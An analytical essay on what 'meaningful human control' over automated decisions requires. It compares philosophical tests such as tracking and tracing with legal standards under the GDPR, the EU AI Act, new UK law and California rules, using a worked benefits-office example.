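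Supporters intend the framework for any AI system. Kozlovski lists applications to surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms, smart homes, self-driving vehicles and military drones. The list shows wide interest in the framework, but less clearly shows its success. Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that nobody has yet developed an explicit framework for healthcare, where a clinician is still clearly in charge.

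### Putting people's reasons in order

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open whose reasons a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that turns right. The driver's nearest reason is to leave the motorway. The plan to go home, the wish to go to bed early and the goal of doing well at work are further away. Other people's reasons, including traffic laws and the norms of society, can be further away still.

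The scale allows simple rules for conflicts between reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, for example, that a system should respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their story, retold by Kozlovski, Lucy takes over the steering of her automated car and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes back control because her wish to drive conflicts with the more distant aim of safety. Lucy does less of the driving, but the car serves her reasons better, so more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

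In the benefits office, the caseworker's click is the nearest reason, the manager's plan to clear a backlog is further away, and the legislator's purpose furthest. The rule would rightly stop the manager from clearing the backlog by refusing everyone with a complicated claim. But the computer applies the legislator's purpose only as the developers coded it. Suppose it misreads a payslip, wrongly places the claimant over the income limit, and blocks the caseworker's attempt to pay. The rule would then keep the error in place and take away the caseworker's authority. The office could avoid this by having the computer flag such conflicts for a person to settle.

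Another proposal is to limit which reasons the system handles. Engineers already define an "operational design domain" for a self-driving car, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, as one design property, an explicit *moral* operational design domain. Kozlovski suggests that such a domain might bar a car from driving onto lawns except in an emergency, and from judging its passenger's choice of destination. The benefits office could let its system add up deposits but not decide whether a sick child is a "good reason" for missing an appointment. An auditor could check a written limit like this, although someone must first decide where to draw it.

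### Nine principles for designers

Calvert tries to make the framework usable by engineers. Drawing on work about weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and on related ideas such as designing AI so that people can contest its decisions, Calvert arrives at nine principles. They would apply to the benefits office roughly as follows:

| Principle | What the benefits office might do |
|---|---|
| Distinguish near from distant control | Separate what caseworkers control from what developers and ministers control |
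| Tracing | Find someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it |
| Tracking | Check that results respond to the law and the facts, and let people contest them |
| Consider the whole system | Test how the software, the staff and the rules work together |
| Use the conditions for both design and evaluation | Apply them before buying the system and again once it is running |
| Keep updating | Correct the software and train the caseworkers as faults come to light |
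| Involve many stakeholders | Ask claimants' groups what the system should take into account |
| Make joint control explicit | Write down which tasks belong to the computer and which to the caseworker |
| Build in redundancy | Have a second safeguard in case the first one fails |

The principles would help an office find people and tasks it had overlooked. They are less useful for deciding whether its oversight is good enough, because they set no threshold. Calvert also admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, since designers must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

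### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

"Reason" has two meanings that can lead to different designs. A motivating reason is the reason somebody acts on, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she still has a motivating reason to take the umbrella, but no normative reason based on the weather.

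Several writers on meaningful human control describe tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theory behind tracking concerns the ability to act on good, or normative, reasons. An addict with an irresistible craving still acts on motivating reasons, such as a desire for a high and a belief that the drug will provide it, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Tracking can draw support from this theory only if it requires a system to respond to normative reasons.

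If tracking requires good reasons, a benefits system fails the tracking condition when it carries out a director's plan to save money by refusing people who qualify, because the director has a motive but no good reason. This result is a clear advantage of the reading. But the reading is a problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say that a weapon can be under meaningful human control during a deliberately unlawful attack, because that weapon would also seem to fail the condition.

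Kozlovski objects that ignoring people's actual motives can also be wrong. A gambler might tell a self-driving car to drive to a casino so they can bet a child's college savings. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to make such choices is itself a normative reason. Similarly, the benefits office should let someone withdraw a valid claim out of pride, even if that is a mistake.

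Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns responsibility:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this, since supporters say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to show who controls it.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with moral theories on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

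An agent-neutral reason is one that anybody would have in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone has reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. By contrast, my reason to visit someone because she is *my* mother is agent-relative. If a car brakes to avoid hurting a child, a utilitarian will say that its driver, designer and regulator all had the same reason to want it to brake. Knowing that the car tracked this reason is not enough to identify which of the three is responsible.

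Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the tracking condition. Or they could use tracing alone to determine responsibility, which Veluwenkamp considers most plausible. That also suits the benefits office, where the legislator, the director and the caseworker all have the same reason to pay someone who qualifies. On this view, the template itself contains two separate tests, tracking for how the system behaves and tracing for who is responsible for it.

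### Tracking as a test of error correction

According to Wilson and colleagues, Eggert finds problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility in the usual idea of meaningful human control. Eggert identifies them in lethal AI systems, but Wilson and colleagues also see them in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. Defenders of the template can offer tracking as an answer to the compliance problem, because a system that responds to the reasons behind the law should usually comply with it. They can offer tracing as an answer to the responsibility problem, but the template has no separate condition for dignity.

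Compliance is close to error correction, but tracking measures the behaviour of the whole system, not the overseer's effect on it. Suppose one office's system gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong each month, and its caseworker confirms every decision. A second office's system gets 100 wrong, but its caseworker corrects 70 of these and wrongly changes 10 correct decisions, which leaves 40 errors. The first office tracks the law and the facts better, but the second has the better overseer, who prevents a net 60 errors a month while the first office's caseworker prevents none.

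An office could repair this by testing for tracking twice. It might prepare 50 claims that differ in ways that should change the result, and run them through the system alone, then through the system with the caseworker. If the system alone gets 40 right and the two together get 46, the caseworker has added six correct results. This measures what the caseworker adds, but only because it uses the comparison on which the error-correction test depends. The office would also need to know how often such claims occur, because all six might be of a kind it sees once a year.

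### Tracing as a test of accountability

Tracing works better as a test of accountability. Like the knowledge-and-authority test, it requires someone who understands the system and knows that others may hold them responsible. On Kozlovski's reading, it also requires that this person can act on their responsibility, which covers much of what authority involves.

However, the tracing condition does not require a forum. Suppose the developer who found the payslip fault accepts responsibility and has the power to correct it, but works for a foreign supplier that no tribunal can summon. The tracing condition is met, because the developer has both kinds of understanding, but nobody can make the developer explain anything. Veluwenkamp distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible from the worry that we cannot tell who is. Resolving both worries would not be enough for accountability, because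 a tribunal may know who is responsible and still be unable to question them.

The tracing condition is also vague about how much the responsible person must understand. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited system. Herbert reasonably believes the system is unbiased, but it has discriminated against April as a Black woman. He may know in general what the system can do and accept responsibility for using it, yet he cannot explain why it advised rejecting April. A loose reading of tracing might count him as suitable, but the accountability test would not, at least for this decision, because he does not know where the system tends to fail.

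Later work partly fills these gaps. According to Kozlovski, Santoni de Sio now distinguishes four responsibility gaps, including one in public accountability. Calvert describes a framework by Verdiesen and colleagues for overseeing autonomous weapons, which adds a layer of governing institutions and covers the time before, during and after a weapon's use. The framework treats accountability as a form of control, so people are accountable to whoever can control them. This is still weaker than accountability to a forum, because a manager can control a caseworker's workload for years without asking the caseworker to explain a refusal.

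### Whether dignity can be one of the reasons

Suppose the benefits system obtains records of the loan directly from Marta's sister's bank. It deducts the €400, finds that Marta is €60 over the limit and refuses her. It would have paid her if the loan had been larger or the limit higher. The director understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. This arrangement satisfies both tracking and tracing, although nobody has read Marta's form or handled her case.

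Defenders of the template can reply that Marta's claim to a hearing is a moral reason. If a system must respond to all relevant moral reasons, it must respond to this one, for example by sending her form to a caseworker before refusing her. A system that does not respond to it fails the tracking condition, however accurate its decisions are.

The reply makes room for dignity. But an auditor cannot tell whether the office has tracked this reason without knowing what the caseworker did with the form. If the caseworker filed it unread, the office only appeared to respond. The auditor therefore still has to apply the attention test, just as that test was still needed when inattention was counted as a "risk".

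Veluwenkamp's distinction adds a difficulty because, if normative reasons are facts, a system can respond to the fact of the loan whatever the source of that information. For dignity, it also matters that the office responds to Marta's account of the loan, which may describe it differently from the bank's records or explain something that no record contains. Defenders could count the fact that she gave an account as a further reason, but they would then have to say what a proper response to it is.

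In both tests, an office changes an input and checks whether the response changes. It changes a relevant fact to test tracking and the claimant's statement to test attention. The tracking test allows the system as a whole to supply the response, while the attention test examines a person's readiness to be moved. A machine that responds to Marta's statement might satisfy someone who accepts the weak claim about dignity, but it would not satisfy supporters of the strong claim, even if it responded perfectly.

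### When reasons do not settle the choice

The tracking condition is easiest to apply when there is one right result. Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to single one out, and calls this "reasons underdetermination". In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value, because tossing a coin would then be a sensible way to choose.

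The rules settle Marta's claim, but they don't settle every decision a benefits office makes. Suppose the office has enough emergency money for one more grant. One applicant is about to lose their heating, and another cannot afford to visit a dying parent. A system might be responding to good reasons whichever applicant it picks, so changing the facts a little may not show whether it chose properly.

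Kozlovski thinks none of the existing proposals solves this problem. Good reasons may fail to settle a choice, and hard choices can arise inside a moral design domain. Kozlovski also objects that the proximity scale seems to need a common unit for measuring reasons, which may not exist. This objection is less convincing, because the scale orders reasons by how closely they influence behaviour, not by how much they matter. But the scale would not help with the emergency grant either, since the two applicants' needs may be equally close to the decision.

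The problem affects tracing too. If the system's explanation for choosing the first applicant is the heating, the caseworker still cannot tell a tribunal why heating counted for more than a last visit. Kozlovski makes the same point about a doctor who has to defend a system's choice of who receives an organ. An explanation that mentions one patient's age or health leaves out everything that favoured the other patient.

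One way to choose in such cases is to adopt a more precise standard, even if the choice of standard is partly arbitrary. Another, defended by the philosopher Ruth Chang, is for a person to commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. Chang's view gives offices a reason to keep a human for these choices, because that person can say what they committed to. But Kozlovski warns that someone who sees good reasons on both sides may be less inclined to contest the system's recommendation, so the caseworker should choose between the applicants before seeing it.

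### Different ideas of control

Robbins analyses the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. As Liu and Xu (2025) summarise this work in *Human-controllable AI*, "control" covers many ways of directing an AI system, and "meaningful" concerns the conditions under which people can regulate a machine and accept moral responsibility for it. Two governments can therefore both support meaningful human control but want different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they have defined their own version, but their definition relies on "relevant" reasons and "proper" understanding, which leaves room for the same disagreements.

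Wood (2026) rejects part of that definition, arguing that people can control systems that do not track their moral reasons. Suppose a smart thermostat keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may become ill in the cold. The thermostat does not track this moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood says the owner still controls it and has simply forgotten an obligation.

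A defender of tracking could reply that the system includes the owner, and that the owner and thermostat together failed to respond to the colleague's condition. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of "control". Wood asks whether somebody can determine what a machine does, which helps a tribunal decide whom to question. Tracking also requires the machine to do what the relevant reasons support, which matters more to the person in the cold room.

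Wood argues that a person can exercise control entirely in advance. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, its operators can keep it away from building sites and farms, use it only at night and limit how long it stays active. If they understand the weapon well enough to set these limits competently, it extends their will even when nobody can stop it after launch. Wood adds that requiring direct human control over every attack would rule out many existing anti-missile defences.

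The benefits office could set similar limits. If 120 of its 1,000 claims a month have the payslip format that the system misreads, the director could send these to the caseworker, who would have 80 minutes for each. This might remove many errors, and the director could answer for the limits. But it would do nothing for people like Marta among the other 880 claimants. Wood also assumes that those who deploy a system act in good faith, but a director under pressure to save money may set limits that are far too loose.

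Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, to which people hand over their judgement. A decision support system can be will-offloading even if a human makes every final choice, because the human may defer to it. In the benefits office, a director who set careful limits could have meaningful control over letters they never see, while a caseworker who approves every letter has none. Wood thinks design and training can prevent this deference, and does not claim that all decision support produces it.

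### The freedom to do less than the law allows

Control through limits may make a weapon obey the law reliably, but *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that this would not be enough. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. But those laws permit force against legitimate targets without requiring it. A soldier may decide not to shoot a retreating enemy even when the law allows it, whereas an autonomous weapon might systematically use all the force the law authorises. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity and to humanity in war.

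Supporters of tracking could program restraint into the weapon, for instance by having it spare retreating soldiers. Wood's account would allow a commander to do the same by setting stricter limits. Either measure could save lives, but the weapon would only be applying a more merciful rule, and nobody would be free to show mercy in a situation the rule does not cover. For Shany and Shereshevsky, what matters is the human capacity to go beyond the letter of the law, which better rules do not fully replace.

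Their argument applies to only part of a benefits office's work. The law does not let the caseworker overlook Marta's €60. But suppose it says that the office "may" recover overpayments. A system that pursued every such debt would be acting lawfully, but a caseworker might decide not to pursue a recently widowed man for €80. Caseworkers may also be more lenient towards people they like, but an auditor could check for such favouritism without taking away their discretion.

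### Three roles and no uniform standard

Another proposal from the weapons debate starts with the purposes of human oversight. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Calvert reviews, hold that a human must fill three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunction from causing unlawful harm. As an "accountability attractor", the human makes it possible to hold someone criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

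These roles correspond closely to error correction, accountability and dignity, so the proposal is a better guide to an overseer's duties than tracking and tracing. The match is weakest for dignity. A soldier who picks a target from a screen exercises moral agency but considers nothing about the person except that they are a lawful target. The third role therefore fits the strong claim, that a human decision matters in itself, better than it fits the attention test. A caseworker could fill the role by personally refusing Marta without reading her statement.

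Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level of control for all weapons. A ban on all autonomy would cover defences against incoming shells, though few people oppose such defences. Control only at the planning stage would be too weak for a weapon that searches an area for hours, because civilians may arrive after its launch. Wood's advance limits have the same problem unless they are very narrow. A human veto is not always enough either, since the machine may act too fast for a person to judge what it is doing.

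They instead choose among five levels of control, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Weapon | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The caseworker decides from the documents |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | The system suggests possible decisions and the caseworker chooses |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | A letter goes out only if the caseworker approves |
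| 4 | A program selects and attacks, but a human can veto it | A letter goes out unless the caseworker stops it |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | A letter goes out and nobody checks it |

If-then rules set the level of human control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A benefits office could have similar rules, such as "if the system would refuse someone who has written a statement, then a caseworker must read it and approve the refusal" and "if the system flags someone for fraud, then a caseworker must decide from the evidence". For a simple award, it might be enough that a caseworker can stop the letter.

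For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the two highest levels of human control the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement. This caution makes sense when a mistake can kill civilians and the alternative is to hold fire. In the benefits office, delay also harms claimants. If a caseworker had to spend half an hour deciding each claim, 680 of the 1,000 claims would still be waiting at the end of the month, though the system would have decided most of them correctly at once. A legislature might therefore reserve the strict default for refusals and accusations, and let the office pay straightforward claims without it.

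## What legal definitions of meaningful oversight test for

The main legal standards for human oversight of civil decisions come from data protection law and, in the EU, a separate law on AI. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, human review under data protection law helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also one of the duties the law imposes. The benefits office can therefore use a caseworker either to stay outside the special rules on automated decisions or to comply with them, and the caseworker has to do different things in each case.

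### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Profiling means analysing personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*, so Article 22 would cover the refusal of Marta's benefit if no human took a real part in it. Rijo traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

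The regulation does not define "solely". The EU's data protection authorities defined it in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record how far a human was involved and at what stage. In a 2019 summary of this guidance and its own, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not routinely apply it.

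Authority matters for all three purposes. Competence mostly serves error correction and accountability, and considering all the relevant data comes closest to attention to the individual. An office could offer a job description, a training record and a log of opened files as evidence that its reviewer meets these conditions. But the hasty caseworker could have all of these and still leave 105 errors where the system alone would leave 100. The guidelines also do not require a named reviewer. A data protection authority can question and fine the benefits office, so the organisation has a forum to answer to, but no particular person has to explain to that forum why Marta was refused.

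If no human was meaningfully involved, the decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The authorities read this as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never complain. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change that reading. For decisions that rest on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the rights to have a human step in, to put their side and to challenge the result.

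A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead. The GDPR requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people but does not list them. The regulation's preamble recommends human intervention in every case, but the preamble is not binding. A borrower rejected by a bank's computer may therefore have a clearer right to a hearing under the GDPR than Marta does.

### What the judges relied on

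In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company argued that its risk team had investigated these cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic. In particular, Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain automated decisions that drew on drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

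The Uber ruling puts the burden of proof on the organisation. If the benefits office claims that a caseworker reviewed Marta's file, the office has to show what that caseworker knew and did. This requirement helps with accountability but is less useful for judging accuracy, because a court could find the review symbolic without deciding whether the drivers had committed fraud.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It wanted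 to avoid a gap in protection, since the bank could not explain how the score was produced and SCHUFA would otherwise not have had to.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a human signature at another organisation. But it addresses how much a decision depends on the system, not whether the human improves the decision. Frequent agreement with the system may reflect poor oversight or an accurate system. If the benefits office's system made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, an excellent caseworker would confirm at least 98 per cent of the decisions. A caseworker who wrongly reversed 50 would seem more independent despite adding errors.

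In February 2025 the court ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Rijo explains that an organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put the disputed information before an authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026), handing over a complex algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.

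The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed if their data had been different. The benefits office could write to Marta that she would have qualified if at least €460 of the €1,660 had been a loan. This would help her contest the decision, but the system could generate the sentence without anyone reading what she wrote about her sister.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 the company's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers and notes that Uber has appealed. *Dutch regulator fines Uber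 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority found no human assessment at all before drivers lost their income. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The case shows that omitting human review can lead to a very large fine, but it does not settle how good that review has to be.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

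The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind these authorities. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI inside products.

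Article 14 mainly concerns providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, while Article 26 concerns deployers, who use it, such as the benefits office.

| Clause | Main purpose | Evidence that would help satisfy it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) and (2): people can effectively oversee the system, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Error correction | Design documents and trials with users | How much risk the overseer must remove |
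| 14(4)(a) and (c): overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Error correction and accountability | Instructions that describe known faults | Whether overseers notice those faults in real files |
| 14(4)(b): overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Error correction | Training and on-screen warnings | Whether the awareness changes what they do |
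| 14(4)(d) and (e): overseers can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | All three | A working override and stop button | Workloads and targets that discourage their use |
| 26(2): deployers assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Accountability and error correction | Appointment letters, certificates and staffing plans | A body that questions the overseer |

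These clauses cover causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. They cover a third, self-control, less fully, through the clause on automation bias and the reference to support. None covers the fourth, which concerns the overseer's intentions. A caseworker who wants to refuse foreigners could be trained, competent and authorised, and a certificate would not reveal that intention.

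The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest. In a European Commission experiment with recruiters and bankers, participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them. Making people aware of a bias is easy to do and record, but it may not change their decisions.

Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 more strictly, as requiring an overseer who is actually prepared and able to intervene, whereas lawyers often read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human whose contribution is necessary for the decision. On Baum and Laux's reading, an unannounced drill would be better evidence of compliance than a training certificate.

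Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A second check can catch mistakes the first person missed, but it adds little if both people defer to the system.

The Act contains little about listening to the person affected. It protects fundamental rights, which in EU law include human dignity. It also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and gives people a right to an explanation of certain harmful decisions. But Articles 14 and 26 would allow an overseer to check Marta's bank records thoroughly without opening her statement.

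### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

In February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify cases where human involvement counts or does not count as meaningful.

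The new law has made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Hogan Lovells describes the change as a move from prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they would affect an office that decides disability claims.

The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) lists five things the human should do or have:

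- Assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome. This serves all three purposes, and a time-stamped log would be evidence of it.
- Be able to influence the outcome. An office could show this by having a caseworker change a test decision and checking that the change takes effect.
- Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. This matters most for accountability, and a written delegation of power would support it.
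- Have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. This serves error correction and accountability.
- Take into account the data and factors behind the decision. This mainly serves error correction.

The review must come before the decision affects the person, and designing the system doesn't count as being involved. The organisation should also keep a record of what the human did. But the list doesn't include a minimum time per file, a required level of accuracy or a duty to consider facts the system ignored. The system in Marta's case used her bank records but not her statement, so a caseworker who checks only those records might meet the last criterion without learning about the loan.

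The guidance expects a human to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Suppose the benefits office sends its caseworker the 200 most doubtful claims, which was the best way to catch errors with limited time. The office would still be making solely automated decisions about the other 800 and would owe those claimants the legal safeguards. That seems reasonable, since the office can still concentrate its checks where they do most good but can't tell the other 800 claimants that a human reviewed their cases.

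A narrower definition of "decision" may leave some people out. The ICO does not count applying a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, as a decision. The benefits office might argue that its system only compares incomes with the legislator's limit. That argument should probably fail in Marta's case, because somebody or something had to determine which deposits were income, but it might succeed for simpler claims.

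The ICO has also applied its test to employers who use automated recruitment tools. Most believed a human was meaningfully involved, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and could have read the candidates' answers.

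This makes organisations' own accounts of their oversight look unreliable, since a manager who glances at a red score could truthfully report having checked it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Not all of that AI made decisions about people, so the figures are not directly comparable with the recruitment findings.

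The guidance was still not final in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it among forthcoming work. The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

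UK law has weaker tests for some public bodies. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The caseworker who confirms all 1,000 decisions unread has that opportunity, so nominal oversight would pass this test. The police and other law enforcement bodies must normally offer people safeguards, but may withhold them to protect an investigation, for example. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review may correct an error, but it does little for a suspect who does not know about the decision and cannot comment on it.

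### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written rules for "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. The state approved them in September 2025, and Rijo reports that the duties concerning this technology apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover businesses that make significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They could apply to a private landlord or lender but would not apply to a public benefits office.

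A business substantially replaces human decisions if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must meet three requirements:

1. They know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

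Knowing how to interpret the output helps with error correction and accountability. Training records would be evidence that reviewers know how, but asking them about old cases would be a better test. Authority helps with accountability in particular. The requirement to analyse other relevant information helps dignity most. If a lender has a statement like Marta's on file, a reviewer who ignores it has not analysed everything relevant. The UK's draft criterion, by contrast, refers to the data on which the decision was based.

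The definition still doesn't require the reviewer to ask the applicant anything or respond to what the applicant wrote. It also doesn't include a measure of whether the reviewer corrects errors or say who may question the reviewer afterwards.

If no human was involved, consumers can generally opt out of the technology. But a business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who must consider relevant information the consumer supplies and can overturn the decision. Human involvement in the original decision would have kept the business outside these rules, but an applicant may get less attention from that human than from the reviewer on appeal.

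### Why authority and competence recur

All the main standards include authority and some form of competence, perhaps because an organisation can document them. The benefits office can write a job description and organise a training course before it decides any claims. To measure how many errors the caseworker catches, it would have to know which decisions were wrong, and to test attention it would need something like paired files. The Uber case also gives companies a reason to document qualifications, since Uber could not show that its reviewers were competent.

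But the wording of the rules does not show why lawmakers and regulators chose it, and there are other explanations. An overseer who lacks authority or knowledge will fail at nearly any purpose, so requiring both is a sensible minimum for a law that serves several purposes. The legal question may also require both, because it concerns a single case. When Marta asks whether a human took part in refusing her claim, a court needs to know what the caseworker knew and could do in her case, and the caseworker's average effect on 1,000 claims does not show this.

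The law may favour authority and competence partly because they are easy to document, but documents alone do not always satisfy regulators. In the ICO's case study, the hiring manager had training and the power to reject the tool's rating, but the ICO also looked at how the manager treated the candidates rated red.

The greater risk may be in how organisations prepare for an inspection. An office that expects an auditor to ask for certificates will collect them. If the auditor instead picked ten refusals and asked the caseworker to explain them, the office would have a reason to give the caseworker enough time to read the files.

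### Whether any standard requires evidence of impact

None of these standards requires an organisation to compare its decisions with those the system would have made alone. An office could comply with each of them without knowing its caseworker's catch rate or wrongful reversal rate.

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest in its aim, which is for oversight to prevent or minimise risks. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems and state how accurate they are. But if the supplier states that the system gets 90 per cent of claims right, the benefits office still has to find out whether the caseworker's review raises or lowers that figure.

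The UK's draft guidance refers to the human's "actual impact on the outcome". It is more sensible to read this as a requirement of readiness, meaning that the review must be able to change the outcome, because a literal reading would disqualify a caseworker who carefully reads a correct decision and confirms it. The ICO's example of an HR manager supports the readiness reading. The manager reviews attendance data from an automated clock and issues a warning that the system had prompted, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement although the manager agreed with the system.

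*What are the ADM safeguards* (ICO, 2026) comes closer to measuring impact. It tells organisations to monitor the results of reviews that people request after a decision, and warns that frequent changes may be a sign of problems with the system. This is useful, but it tests the system rather than the reviewers. If reviewers overturn 30 of 100 refusals, the system may be unreliable, or the reviewers may be giving way to people who complain forcefully. The organisation would have to re-examine the overturned refusals to find out which.

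Lawmakers could require more, such as making large public offices publish their error rates before and after human review each year, based on a random sample. This would be practical for benefit claims, where rules and records usually show which decisions were right. It would be much harder for recruitment, where nobody can observe how well the rejected candidates would have done. A small employer might also make too few decisions to measure its error rate reliably. These are good reasons not to impose one statistical test on everyone, but they do not justify exempting an office that decides 1,000 claims a month.

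### How far a right to be heard serves dignity

The rights to express a view and contest a decision serve dignity better than the tests of human involvement. The UK's Article 22C requires that people facing a significant solely automated decision be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should consider any new information the person provides. Marta could therefore make the reviewer read about the loan.

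Like an appeal, these rights apply only after the decision and help only the people who use them. The office would have up to a month to act on Marta's request, and could take two more months if the request was complex.

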